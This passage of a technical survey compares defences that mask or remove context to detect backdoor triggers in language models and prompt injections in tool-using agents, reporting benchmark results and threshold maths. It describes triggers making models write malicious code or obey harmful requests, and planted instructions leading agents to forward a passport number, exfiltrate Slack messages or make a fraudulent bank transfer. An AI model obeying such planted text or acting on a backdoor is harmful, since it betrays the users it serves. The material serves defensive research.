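| Attack | ONION | Influence alone | Independence alone | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDLM, malicious code | 29% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| BadDLM, harmful requests | 51% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
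| BadDLM, changed attribute | 19% | 67% | 84% | 99% |
| BadDLM, inserted content | 12% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| ShadowMask, average of eight triggers | 56% | 46% | 66% | 99% |

For inserted content, influence alone had an AUC of 0.503, which is no better than chance. The trigger probably changes the model's first predictions only slightly. The median suspicion score for inserted content was 0.08, compared with 4.56 for malicious code.

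The independence score alone was perfect against three of the four BadDLM backdoors, so most of the success there came from recognising a word that did not fit. Influence mattered more for ShadowMask, where adding it raised the detection rate from 66% to 99%. The main tests used rare words or a word in an unusual place, which favours the independence score. Wang and colleagues also tested common words and other ways to evade detection.

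The probabilities $c$ and $m$ come from the model under test, which may contain a backdoor. The backdoor can help detection. When Wang and colleagues took the probabilities from an untampered model instead, the detection rate fell from 99% to 46% for ShadowMask but stayed at 99% for BadDLM. ShadowMask's training mixes the trigger with mask symbols, so it may make the trigger more probable when the whole prompt is masked. That would raise $m$ only in the tampered model.

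### Removing the backdoor once the trigger is known

Because UNMASK identifies the trigger, the defender can also use the trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues make two copies of the backdoored model and keep one unchanged as a teacher. They train the other copy to match the teacher's predictions on clean prompts, both when the trigger is added to the copy's prompts and when it isn't. The copy learns to ignore the trigger, and the training requires neither correct answers nor an untampered model.

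Training on 512 clean prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. The average quality of answers to clean prompts was 3.57 out of 5 before training and 3.56 after, although it fell from 3.76 to 3.38 for one of the Dream-7B models. The attack success rate remained highest, at 4% to 5%, for backdoors that made the model obey harmful requests. The backdoor may not account for all of these successes, because one of these models already obeyed 18% of the harmful requests without the trigger.

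### Models that write from left to right

UNMASK does not transfer directly to models such as Llama and GPT, which generate text one token at a time. These models calculate a token's probability from the preceding text only, so they do not directly measure how well "sudo" at the start of a prompt fits the words after it. A single pass over the prompt also predicts only the next token, while a trigger may affect a later part of the answer. The defender would have to generate an answer for every masked copy or measure how masking changes the probability of an answer the model has already given.

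Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, take an existing answer but use gradients instead of masks. They start from one harmful answer $r$ that a user has reported. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ of the prompt $x$ inside the model, the token's saliency is

$$S_i=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\log P(r\mid x)\big\rVert .$$

Patcher divides a prompt's tokens into high-saliency and low-saliency groups and treats the high-saliency group as the trigger. In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2026" in front of a harmful request. Patcher can find phrases of any length, but it almost always finds a high-saliency group, even if the prompt contains no trigger. It can therefore help a defender repair a model after an incident, but it does not determine whether a new prompt is an attack.

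Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, remove the entire prompt. They study attacks in which planted text leads an untampered model through false reasoning to a wrong answer, which makes these attacks closer to prompt injection than to an ordinary backdoor. For each token $r_t$ of the reasoning, STAR calculates how much the prompt $x$ raises its probability:

$$s_t=\log P(r_t\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})-\log P(r_t\mid r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

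It then keeps a running total, $g_t=\max(0,\,g_{t-1}+s_t-k)$, and flags the input if the total becomes too high. The constant $k$ allows for the normal effect of a prompt. Suppose $k$ is 1 and a token has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt. If its probability without the prompt is 0.3, then $s_t$ is 0.69 and the total falls. If its probability without the prompt is instead 0.05, then $s_t$ is 2.48 and the total rises by 1.48.

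On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the AUC was between 0.989 and 1.000 across three attacks and five sets of reasoning problems. ONION's AUC ranged from 0.315 to 0.975. Removing the whole prompt shows that the prompt has an unusually strong effect, but doesn't identify the words responsible.

To find triggers that make a model obey harmful requests, *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang et al., 2025) instead attaches the suspect prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model stops refusing, the prompt probably contains a trigger. The method samples several answers with and without the suspect prompt and compares their first few words, so it needs only black-box access. The average AUC was above 0.996 on three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. Like the transplant test on images, the method requires the trigger to work on other inputs.

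Other checks suggest that single tokens may not carry the clearest signal in these models. *LLMScan* (2024) compares the causal effects of individual tokens with those of the model's layers. In detecting one type of backdoor, it scored between 0.67 and 0.70 out of 1 with tokens and between 0.87 and 0.96 with layers. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) examines how the words of an answer attend to the prompt and finds that a trigger makes the attention heads behave more alike, much as local triggers do in vision transformers. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ignores the prompt and looks for a run of output words that the model generated with unusually high confidence.

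Some triggers have no word to mask, such as the input length used in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). A gradient-based method for scoring tokens correctly identified the trigger word "cf" in an ordinary backdoored model. When the trigger was length, the method gave high scores to words near and beyond the point where the text became long enough to activate the backdoor.

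## Removing context to find what caused an agent's action

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a web page, sending an email or transferring money. The model reads the result of each call and then proposes the next one. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft replies. One message contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger.

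Masking one token at a time, as in the search for backdoor triggers, is poorly suited to this attack because a planted paragraph may have no single decisive word. The paragraph also may not look suspicious. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected text, missed an instruction that He and colleagues presented as company procedure. According to the planted text, a "post-onboarding protocol" required the agent to send all Slack messages to an outside website.

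The defences below therefore start from the agent's proposed action and test whether the user's request or the outside text caused it. They remove or change part of the context, run a model again and compare the results.

### Leaving out one part at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score each part of the context by how much less likely the action becomes without it:

$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

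Here $C$ is the full context, $Y$ is the proposed action written out as text, and $X$ is either the user's request or the result of one tool call. Longer actions tend to produce larger differences, so CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action, $|Y|$. With $U$ for the user's request, it flags a tool result $S$ if

$$\frac{\Delta_S(Y)}{|Y|}>\frac{\Delta_U(Y)}{|Y|}-\tau .$$

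At the default $\tau=0$, this means the tool result influenced the action more than the user did. A higher $\tau$ flags more results.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Anna the time of tomorrow's meeting, and the agent reads the calendar and a newsletter. In the benign case, it proposes an email to Anna. In the attacked case, the newsletter contains an instruction to send the calendar to a stranger, and the agent proposes doing that instead. Both actions are 10 tokens long, and the log-probabilities in this example are invented.

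| Part removed | Benign: log-probability | Benign: score per token | Attacked: log-probability | Attacked: score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.0 | | −3.0 | |
| User's request | −14.0 | 1.20 | −3.5 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | −6.0 | 0.40 | −3.2 | 0.02 |
| Newsletter | −2.1 | 0.01 | −23.0 | 2.00 |

The user's request has the most influence in the benign case. The calendar also matters because it contains the meeting time, but its score is well below 1.20. In the attacked case, the agent would have proposed almost the same email without the user's request, and only the newsletter scores higher than that request.

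CausalArmor runs this test only before actions that could do harm, such as sending, writing or executing something, and lets the agent search and read freely. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities the test needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates the scores instead. This works only if the two models respond to the same text in similar ways. Kim and colleagues tried substitute models of several sizes with an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, and the defence stopped nearly all attacks when the substitute had more than about 12 billion parameters.

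### Cleaning the text and the agent's reasoning

When CausalArmor flags a tool result, another language model rewrites the flagged text, with instructions to remove commands and keep facts relevant to the user's request. CausalArmor then replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged result with a placeholder, and the agent proposes a new action. In the published algorithm, the agent executes this action without a second check.

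An example from Kim and colleagues shows why the agent's earlier reasoning must also be removed. An agent read a landlord's notice of a rent increase, in which an attacker had planted a false message that the file was in "preview mode" and that a bank transfer would unlock it. After the notice was cleaned, the agent still made the transfer because it had already written that it needed to. When that reasoning was also removed, it looked up the scheduled rent payment instead. Across all their tests, removing the reasoning reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

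Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with instructions planted in the tool results. The table averages results over three wordings of the planted instructions. Clean task success is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

| Model | Attack success without and with CausalArmor | Clean task success without and with CausalArmor | Task success under attack without and with CausalArmor |
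|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% / 0.5% | 53.6% / 56.3% | 43.8% / 52.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% / 0.2% | 89.4% / 82.5% | 83.8% / 83.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% / 0.1% | 92.8% / 86.6% | 90.0% / 87.7% |

PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, blocked about as many attacks but completed only 41.2%, 74.2% and 77.3% of the clean tasks on the same three models. Cleaning only the results that dominate an action therefore preserved more useful information.

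CausalArmor also did well in DoomArena, a simulated shop where a second language model follows the conversation and rewrites product entries to mislead the agent. With Gemini 3 Pro, attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while clean task success fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

### Keeping the facts but weakening the instructions

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any instructions. AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues built, tries to separate the two. Its ideal measure for a tool call $c$ resembles the leave-one-out score:

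$$\mathrm{CE}(c)=\log p(c)-\log p^{(0)}(c)$$

In this formula, $p(c)$ is the probability of the call given the original outside text, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is its probability given a version that still informs the agent but no longer directs it. AttriGuard can't calculate either value through an ordinary commercial interface, so it checks whether the call still appears when the agent runs on a rewritten version:

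1. A language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so that an order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for one.
2. AttriGuard runs the agent again with the user's request, the agent's actual past actions and the rewritten results. Keeping the past actions the same prevents small differences in planning from accumulating.
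3. If the second run does not call the same function, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the function and its arguments both match, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.
4. In place of the result of a blocked call, the agent receives a warning and a reminder to continue with the user's task.

A stronger setting also removes claims that one action is necessary for another, such as "Payment to A is required to complete this task." Turning structures into sentences without rewriting the commands was too weak. It let 12.2% of attacks succeed in a test with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with none at the normal setting.

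The agent still works from the original text. When He and colleagues gave it only the rewritten version, no attacks succeeded, but its success rate on clean tasks was 61.8% instead of 70.6%, because the rewriting damaged details the agent needed.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. None of the four standard attacks they tried succeeded. With AttriGuard, Llama's task success without attacks fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, and its task success under attack was almost unchanged at about 48%. Gemini's task success rose from 57.6% to 67.4% without attacks and from 42.7% to 52.3% under attack. The rise without attacks is odd for a system that only blocks calls, but it may come from an extra instruction AttriGuard gives the agent to make independent calls together.

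Long tasks are harder because every legitimate call has to pass the test. Some travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and Llama's success on the travel tasks without an attack fell by roughly 20%.

AttriGuard did much worse on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Attack success fell on all four models, but 17.0% to 51.6% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. They attribute "a non-trivial fraction" of the remaining successes to this but give no number, so it is unclear how many were real failures of the defence.

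### Masking the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual test by masking the user's request, the part of the context that the defender trusts. An action that came from the request should disappear once the request is masked, so MELON treats an unchanged action as a warning sign that planted text caused it.

MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the tool results and follow any instructions in them. It never executes the tool calls from this masked run, but compares them with the calls that the agent proposes for the real task. It stores the masked run's calls for later comparison because that run follows the planted instructions at once, whereas the real run may finish part of the user's task first.

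To compare two calls, MELON writes each one as a short text, converts the texts into embeddings and raises an alarm if their similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and the amount. When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's complete responses instead of only the calls, attack success on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the text around the call differed between the runs even when the harmful call was the same.

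They tested MELON on AgentDojo with four attacks. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Attack success without and with MELON | Clean task success without and with MELON | Task success under attack without and with MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% / 0.2% | 80.4% / 68.0% | 69.1% / 58.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% / 1.0% | 57.7% / 50.5% | 46.5% / 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% / 1.3% | 74.9% / 63.9% | 54.7% / 46.3% |

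Task success under attack falls because MELON ends the whole task when it raises an alarm. On GPT-4o, a version that also repeats the user's request after each tool result had a task success rate of 68.7% under attack and an attack success rate of 0.3%.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attack worked through the agent's written answer, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no harmful tool call to compare. AttriGuard treats such attacks as out of scope for the same reason.

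The paper's full title calls MELON a "provable" defence, but the proof is much weaker than the certificates for image patches. It concerns a version that averages the similarity over $n$ different neutral prompts and raises an alarm above a threshold $\theta$. If an attack has an expected similarity of $\mu$, and $\mu$ is greater than $\theta$, the probability of missing it is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}.$$

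With $\mu=0.7$, $\theta=0.5$ and 100 prompts, this is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. However, the proof assumes that the attack's similarity exceeds the threshold on average, and whether this holds is what a defender would most like to know. More prompts do not help against an attack that works through the written answer. CausalArmor's theoretical bound has a similar limitation, because it assumes that cleaning removes the planted text's advantage.

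### Changing the request and the outside text over several steps

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the user's request and the outside text. After each tool result, it can run the model in four combinations, pairing either the real request or a probe with either the original outside text or a cleaned version, without executing any tool calls. The probe is a question to the model about whether the outside text contains attempts to control the agent, which passages contain them and what action they would cause. The method deletes those passages to make the cleaned version.

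Let $a$ be the action that the agent proposes for the user and $b$ the action that the probe brings out. Two scores measure whether each action depends on the deleted passages:

$$S^L=p_{\text{request, original}}(a)-p_{\text{request, cleaned}}(a)$$

$$S^M=p_{\text{probe, original}}(b)-p_{\text{probe, cleaned}}(b)$$

Each $p$ is the share of runs in which the action appears. The tests used one run per combination, so each $p$ is either 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are positive.

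In one AgentDojo task, a user wanted to schedule a lunch. The description of an existing calendar event contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message.

| Step | Action the agent proposed | $S^L$ | $S^M$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up a contact | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 | create the lunch event | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | read the unread email | 1 | 1 | yes |

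The probe revealed the planted instruction at the first step, but the agent was still doing what the user wanted, so AgentSentry let it continue. At the third step, the agent no longer proposed the same action when the passage was removed.

Two further rules use earlier steps. One raises an alarm if the agent proposes a consequential action that the probe recently brought out. The other looks for a gradual shift of influence from the user to the outside text over three steps:

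$$R=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,-\beta^U)+\max(0,\beta^M)\big)\ge 0.25$$

Here $\beta^M$ is the slope of $S^M$ over the three steps, and $\beta^U$ is the slope of a score for how much the action depends on the user's request. At least one of the three $S^M$ scores must also be positive.

This rule caught an attack planted in hotel reviews, which told the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer. The agent's next call was legitimate, and the agent still made it after cleaning, so $S^L$ was 0. But the values of $S^M$ were 0, 0 and 1, a slope of 0.5, which gives $R=0.25$. The two zeros came from steps where AgentSentry could not apply the test, so the rule reacted to the first sign of planted text rather than to a gradual change.

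After an alarm, the agent proposes a new action based on the cleaned text and continues. Zhang and colleagues compared this with stopping, using Qwen3-Max on 560 attacked office tasks. No attacks succeeded either way, but the agent completed 92.3% of the tasks when it could continue and 55.4% when it had to stop.

### How the four defences compare

Zhang and colleagues also ran all four defences on the same version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks and 97 clean tasks. The table averages their results for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max over three types of attack. An intervention on a clean task counts as a false positive.

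| Defence | Attack success | Task success under attack | Clean task success | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 49.4% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| CausalArmor | 12.4% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| AttriGuard | 4.3% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| MELON | 1.5% | 33.0% | 66.3% | 17.5% |
| AgentSentry | 0.0% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 3.8% |

False positives do more harm in some systems than in others. CausalArmor intervened on more than half of the clean tasks, but an unnecessary cleaning often does no harm, and success on clean tasks fell by only about nine points.

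AgentSentry performed best in a test that its own developers ran, and CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much worse in that test than in their original papers. The models and attacks were different, which may explain part of the gap. But results vary even for the same model. On Llama 3.3 70B, MELON let through an average of 1.3% of attacks in Zhu and colleagues' test and 10.5% in He and colleagues' test, although both used AgentDojo. Defenders should therefore test these systems on their own agents before choosing one.

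All four defenses did worse on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacked workflows in which the planted text had to persist through as many as 24 documents or other items, sometimes in the agent's memory or in scattered pieces. Attacks succeeded 11 times against AgentSentry, 37 times against CausalArmor and 71 times against AttriGuard. They succeeded 32 times against MELON, which kept the number that low only by withholding the message the user had asked the agent to send, so it completed none of the tasks properly.

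In half of the workflows, the agent sent an authorised message to the right person, but the planted text made it include information the user had not asked for. Without the rule that looks back over three steps, successful attacks of this kind rose from 7 to 43 out of 48.

### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

Users sometimes want outside text to direct the agent. For example, AgentDojo includes requests to pay the bill in a file and to do everything on an online to-do list. The resulting action depends on both the user's request and the document, so there is no clear answer to which one caused it. Removing either could make the action very unlikely, and CausalArmor's decision would then depend on which of the two high scores happened to be larger.

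MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks with GPT-4o, all of this type. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms indicate real security risks, because the agent would carry out unverified instructions. They are right about the risk, since anyone who can edit the bill can change the account number. But the user did ask the agent to pay the bill, and an agent that always refuses can't be used for that task.

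He and colleagues instead exclude cases in which the user lets a document fully determine the action that the attacker wants. They removed 4 of 96 user tasks from their AgentDojo test for this reason or because the attack involved only text, so AttriGuard's success rate doesn't cover them. AttriGuard's scope still includes cases in which the user gives a document partial control. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page's language may determine which of the two gets the email, but nothing on the page can authorize an email to Carol.

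Cleaning can help when a document mixes legitimate facts with a planted command. In the landlord example, the user had told the agent to follow the notice "precisely", and CausalArmor removed the false bank transfer but kept the rent increase. A to-do list is harder to clean because its legitimate content also consists of commands.

AgentSentry's probe does not treat an ordinary procedure as an attempt at control just because it mentions an action, so it should avoid flagging some legitimate documents. After an alarm, it also requires sensitive details, such as a recipient, to be supported by the user's request, the trusted system or the remaining text. But a false account number in an otherwise normal bill would have that support. Rerunning the model can show that a payment depends on the bill, but it cannot verify that the bill is genuine.

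He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. For a payment, the user could check the recipient and amount before the agent sends the money.

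## Setting the alarm threshold and the cost per input

Most masking checks produce a number, such as UNMASK's suspicion score for a prompt. The defender must decide, usually from clean inputs alone, how high that number must be to trigger an alarm.

### Choosing a threshold from clean inputs

For UNMASK, Wang and colleagues score $N$ clean prompts and choose a target false positive rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the $k$-th highest score, where

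$$k=\lceil \alpha N\rceil .$$

With 50 clean prompts and a target of 5%, $\alpha N$ is 2.5, which rounds up to 3. The threshold is therefore the third-highest clean score, and UNMASK flags any new prompt that scores higher. If the three highest clean scores were 0.31, 0.22 and 0.17, the threshold would be 0.17, so UNMASK would flag a new prompt scoring 0.20 but not one scoring 0.15.

The expected false positive rate follows from a ranking argument. If a new clean prompt comes from the same source as the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when the defender ranks them all together. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes first, second or third, so the expected rate is

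$$\frac{k}{N+1}=\frac{3}{51}\approx 5.9\% .$$

This is slightly above the target. A defender who wants an expected rate of at most 5% can use the second-highest score, which gives 2/51, or 3.9%.

These rates are averages over many possible sets of 50 prompts, and a single set may happen to contain unusually low scores. If there are no ties, the false positive rate follows a beta distribution, with a standard deviation of

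$$\sqrt{\frac{k(N+1-k)}{(N+1)^2(N+2)}}=\sqrt{\frac{3\times 48}{51^2\times 52}}\approx 3.3\text{ percentage points}.$$

About one set in nine would give a false positive rate above 10%. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold would be the 50th-highest score, and the expected false positive rate would be 5.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on models without a backdoor, using 50 clean prompts to set the threshold and 50 others to measure the false positive rate. The rate ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% across eight settings and averaged 6.3%, close to the expected 5.9%.

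The ranking argument fails if the prompts in deployment differ from those used to set the threshold. Length could matter, for example, because UNMASK uses the highest score of any token, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high one. In a test with 500 clean coding prompts, the false positive rate was 2.4% for prompts of up to 50 tokens and between 3.9% and 7.0% for longer ones, but it did not rise steadily with length. A single threshold was good enough in this test, though the longest prompt had only 128 tokens.

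A defender has to set the threshold separately for each model, because thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.348 across the 40 backdoored models. The 50 clean prompts used to set the threshold must contain no triggers. If three of them did, the third-highest score would probably belong to an attack, and UNMASK would miss many similar attacks.

### How many alarms are real

As the PatchProc example showed, false alarms can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is attacked, and the check has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

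$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table applies the rates that Chou and colleagues measured for SentiNet on ImageNet, 98.5% and 4.8%, to 100,000 inputs.

| Attacked inputs | Attacks flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 4,800 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 98 | 4,795 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 985 | 4,752 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,850 | 4,320 | 70% |

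About 95% of the alarms in the test were real, because the test included almost as many successful attacks as clean pictures. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise about 49 false alarms for every real one.

For half the alarms to be real at that attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Fifty clean inputs are too few to set a threshold for that rate. Even if the defender used the highest of the 50 scores as the threshold, the expected false positive rate would be 1/51, or about 2%. To reach an expected rate of 0.1%, the defender would need at least 999 clean inputs.

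Small tests also leave the false positive rate uncertain. AgentSentry, the agent defence from Zhang and colleagues, intervened on 2 of 97 clean tasks with GPT-4o, or 2.1%. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25% to 7.25%. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack and AgentSentry caught every attack, about 29% of its alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 0.25%, but only 1.4% at a rate of 7.25%.

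### Combining frames and tests

A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence. On video, SentiNet flagged 93.7% of attacked frames and 9.8% of clean ones. If it raised an alarm only when at least six frames in a group of ten looked suspicious, and errors in different frames were independent, it would flag 99.98% of attacked groups and only 0.013% of clean ones. If one group in 1,000 were attacked, about 88% of alarms would be real, compared with about 1% if it judged each frame alone at the same attack rate.

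The real improvement is likely to be smaller because errors tend to recur in neighbouring frames. If all ten frames always produced the same error, voting would not help. Chou and colleagues' majority vote made no mistakes, but their clean video had only 610 frames, enough for 61 votes. Even if the votes were independent, an underlying false positive rate of 4% would produce no errors in 61 votes about 8% of the time.

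Continuous use also requires many decisions. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 10,800 groups of ten frames an hour. Even at the optimistic rate of 0.013%, a car would get more than one false alarm an hour.

A second test can filter the alarms from the first. Suppose it confirms 95% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, SentiNet's 98 true and 4,795 false alarms would fall to about 94 and 240, so 28% of the remaining alarms would be real. This again assumes independent errors, but a clean picture that sets off a false alarm in one masking test may well do so in another. Jujutsu's repair stage, for example, removed nine in ten false alarms on ImageNette but little more than half on ImageNet.

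### Queries and running time

The number of copies the model must process gives a rough comparison that does not depend on hardware.

| Check | Copies per input |
|---|---|
| Jujutsu | 2 pasted copies and at most 1 repaired copy, plus gradient calculations |
| TRIM | about 4 for small pictures, 52 for large ones |
| UNMASK | number of tokens plus 2, or 15 to 69 in the timing tests |
| TRACE | about 80 |
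| BackdoorIDS | about 192 |
| SentiNet | 200 for each suspect region, up to 600, plus the picture's segments |
| PatchCleanser | 36 if the labels agree, up to 666 different copies otherwise |
| CertMask | 1,176 |

Some copies take longer to process than others, and some systems spend most of their time on other work. The published times below also come from different graphics processors, so small differences between them mean little.

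| System | Hardware and year | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Tesla K80, 2018–2020 | about 2.5 s per picture |
| TRIM with diffusion | RTX 4090, 2026 | 5.87 s per refill |
| TRIM with simple interpolation | same computer, 2026 | 0.020 s per refill |
| UNMASK | one H200, 2026 | 0.09–0.95 s per prompt |
| MRCert | one RTX 3090, 2026 | 34 hours for the ImageNet validation set |

SentiNet's figure is partly an estimate. Chou and colleagues measured 2 seconds for segmenting the picture and 0.4 seconds for Grad-CAM. Running the network on the test pictures took 2.5 seconds, but they blamed this on inefficient software and assumed 0.1 seconds instead. With the measured time, the total would be 4.9 seconds. The segmentation step did not run on a graphics processor, so a faster one would not shorten it.

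Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that each refill in TRIM takes 5.87 seconds, so testing 52 segments one after another would take about five minutes. In another of their tests, refilling a similar number of segments took only about 7 seconds per picture, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure unless the refills ran in parallel or used a faster method. Simple interpolation would refill all 52 segments in about one second, and a smaller segmentation network cuts segmentation time from 0.53 to 0.022 seconds. However, the main ImageNet-10 results come from the slower tools, so they do not show how well the fast combination detects attacks.

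How long UNMASK takes depends on the length of the prompt. It took 0.09 seconds for prompts averaging 13 tokens on Dream-7B and 0.95 seconds for prompts averaging 67 tokens on LLaDA-8B. Generating a full answer took 5.3 to 62.5 times as long as the check. When the models generated eight answers at once, each answer took only 1.9 to 11.8 times as long as the check, so UNMASK could increase the processing time per answer on a busy server by as much as half. Long documents would take much longer to check, since a 10,000-token prompt needs 10,002 copies of that length.

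MRCert takes 34 hours on the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues give 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. A defender who only wants to know the certified accuracy runs the certification once, before deployment. MRCert can also certify incoming pictures, in which case it has to run on every input.

### What the agent defences add

Agent defences add model calls at many steps of a task. MELON runs the agent a second time. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, does this too, and also uses model calls to rewrite new tool results and sometimes to judge an action. CausalArmor runs one batch on a smaller model before each risky action and makes further calls only after an alarm.

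Kim and colleagues compared running times on AgentDojo, with an undefended agent set to 1.

| Defence | Clean tasks | Attacked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 1.22–1.30 | 1.43–1.96 |
| PromptArmor | 1.78–2.44 | 1.98–2.71 |
| MELON | 2.21–2.31 | 2.41–3.12 |

The ranges cover two or three agent models. Zhang and colleagues measured AgentSentry separately, using Qwen3-Max. On clean tasks, AgentSentry raised the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0, tokens from 4,654 to 11,698, and time from 17 to 38 seconds. On attacked tasks, AgentSentry took 50 seconds and AttriGuard 53, compared with 26 for an undefended agent. AttriGuard took longer than AgentSentry even though it made fewer calls (7.9 versus 9.6), so the number of calls alone does not determine the delay.

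### Caching, batching and screening in stages

Caching saves work when inputs repeat. Once TRIM's cache leaves only about 28% of segments to refill, the time for a large picture would fall from five minutes to about 84 seconds. AttriGuard stores each rewritten tool result, so it doesn't have to rewrite the whole history at every step.

Batching runs many masked copies through the model at once, which UNMASK can do because no copy depends on another's result. Batching shortens the wait, but the processor still has to do all the calculations and hold the batch in memory. CausalArmor's batch contains two copies of the context plus one for each tool result, and Kim and colleagues suggest splitting it if it becomes too large.

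Screening in stages reserves expensive work for suspicious inputs. If the first check takes $c_1$ seconds and flags a share $r$ of inputs, and the second takes $c_2$ seconds, the average cost is

$$c_1+r\,c_2 .$$

If the first check takes 0.5 seconds per input and sends the 5% it flags to a second check that takes 6 seconds, the average time per input is 0.8 seconds. The second check can't catch attacks that the first one misses, so the first threshold should be low enough to let few attacks through.

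The first check saves no computation if it flags too many inputs. CausalArmor was fast in Kim and colleagues' tests, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it intervened on more than half of the clean tasks. At that rate, it often runs the cleaning step it is designed to avoid. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CausalArmor can need almost as much computation as cleaning everything if an attacker causes many alarms.

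### What to do with a flagged input

A defender can reject a flagged input, repair it, send it to a person or switch to a safe mode. The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much each mistake costs. If a share $p$ of alarms is real, rejecting every flagged input is worthwhile when

$$p\times\text{cost of accepting an attack}>(1-p)\times\text{cost of rejecting a clean input}.$$

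When 2% of alarms are real, rejecting flagged inputs is worthwhile only if accepting an attack does at least 49 times as much harm as rejecting a clean input. This may well be true of a chatbot that could output a command to delete files, since a user whose prompt is wrongly rejected can rephrase it. UNMASK also saves the compute needed to generate an answer when it withholds a prompt.

Rejecting an input does more harm when it ends a long task. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 560 attacked office tasks, stopping at every alarm instead of continuing with cleaned text lost 207 tasks.

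Repairing a flagged input keeps the system working but can introduce new errors. If 100 of 100,000 pictures were attacked, repair at TRIM's average rates on CIFAR-10 would stop about 94 of the attacks and mislabel about 6,050 more clean pictures. Repairing every flagged picture automatically would make sense only if a successful attack did more harm than about 64 ordinary mistakes. A bad repair might also delete a fact an agent needs, or leave enough of a planted instruction for the attack to succeed.

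A person who has time to review the alarms can prevent many of these errors. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, SentiNet would produce about 4,900 alarms per 100,000 inputs. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 82 hours, and a reviewer who sees 49 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing them too quickly. Review is more practical for rare, high-stakes actions such as bank transfers. Kim and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm high-risk actions and limiting an agent's tools so that a missed attack can do less harm.

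A car or robot often cannot wait for a person, so it needs a safe mode, such as slowing down or stopping. The right mode depends on the situation, since an unnecessary stop may be harmless in a warehouse but dangerous on a motorway.

A system could also use MRCert's certificates to decide how to treat each input, acting automatically on certified labels and handling the rest more cautiously. For 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, however, MRCert correctly labels and certifies only 57.8% of clean pictures. Up to 42% of clean inputs would therefore need a slower or more cautious response, which is too many for human review in most applications.

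## Testing whether an attacker can evade the check

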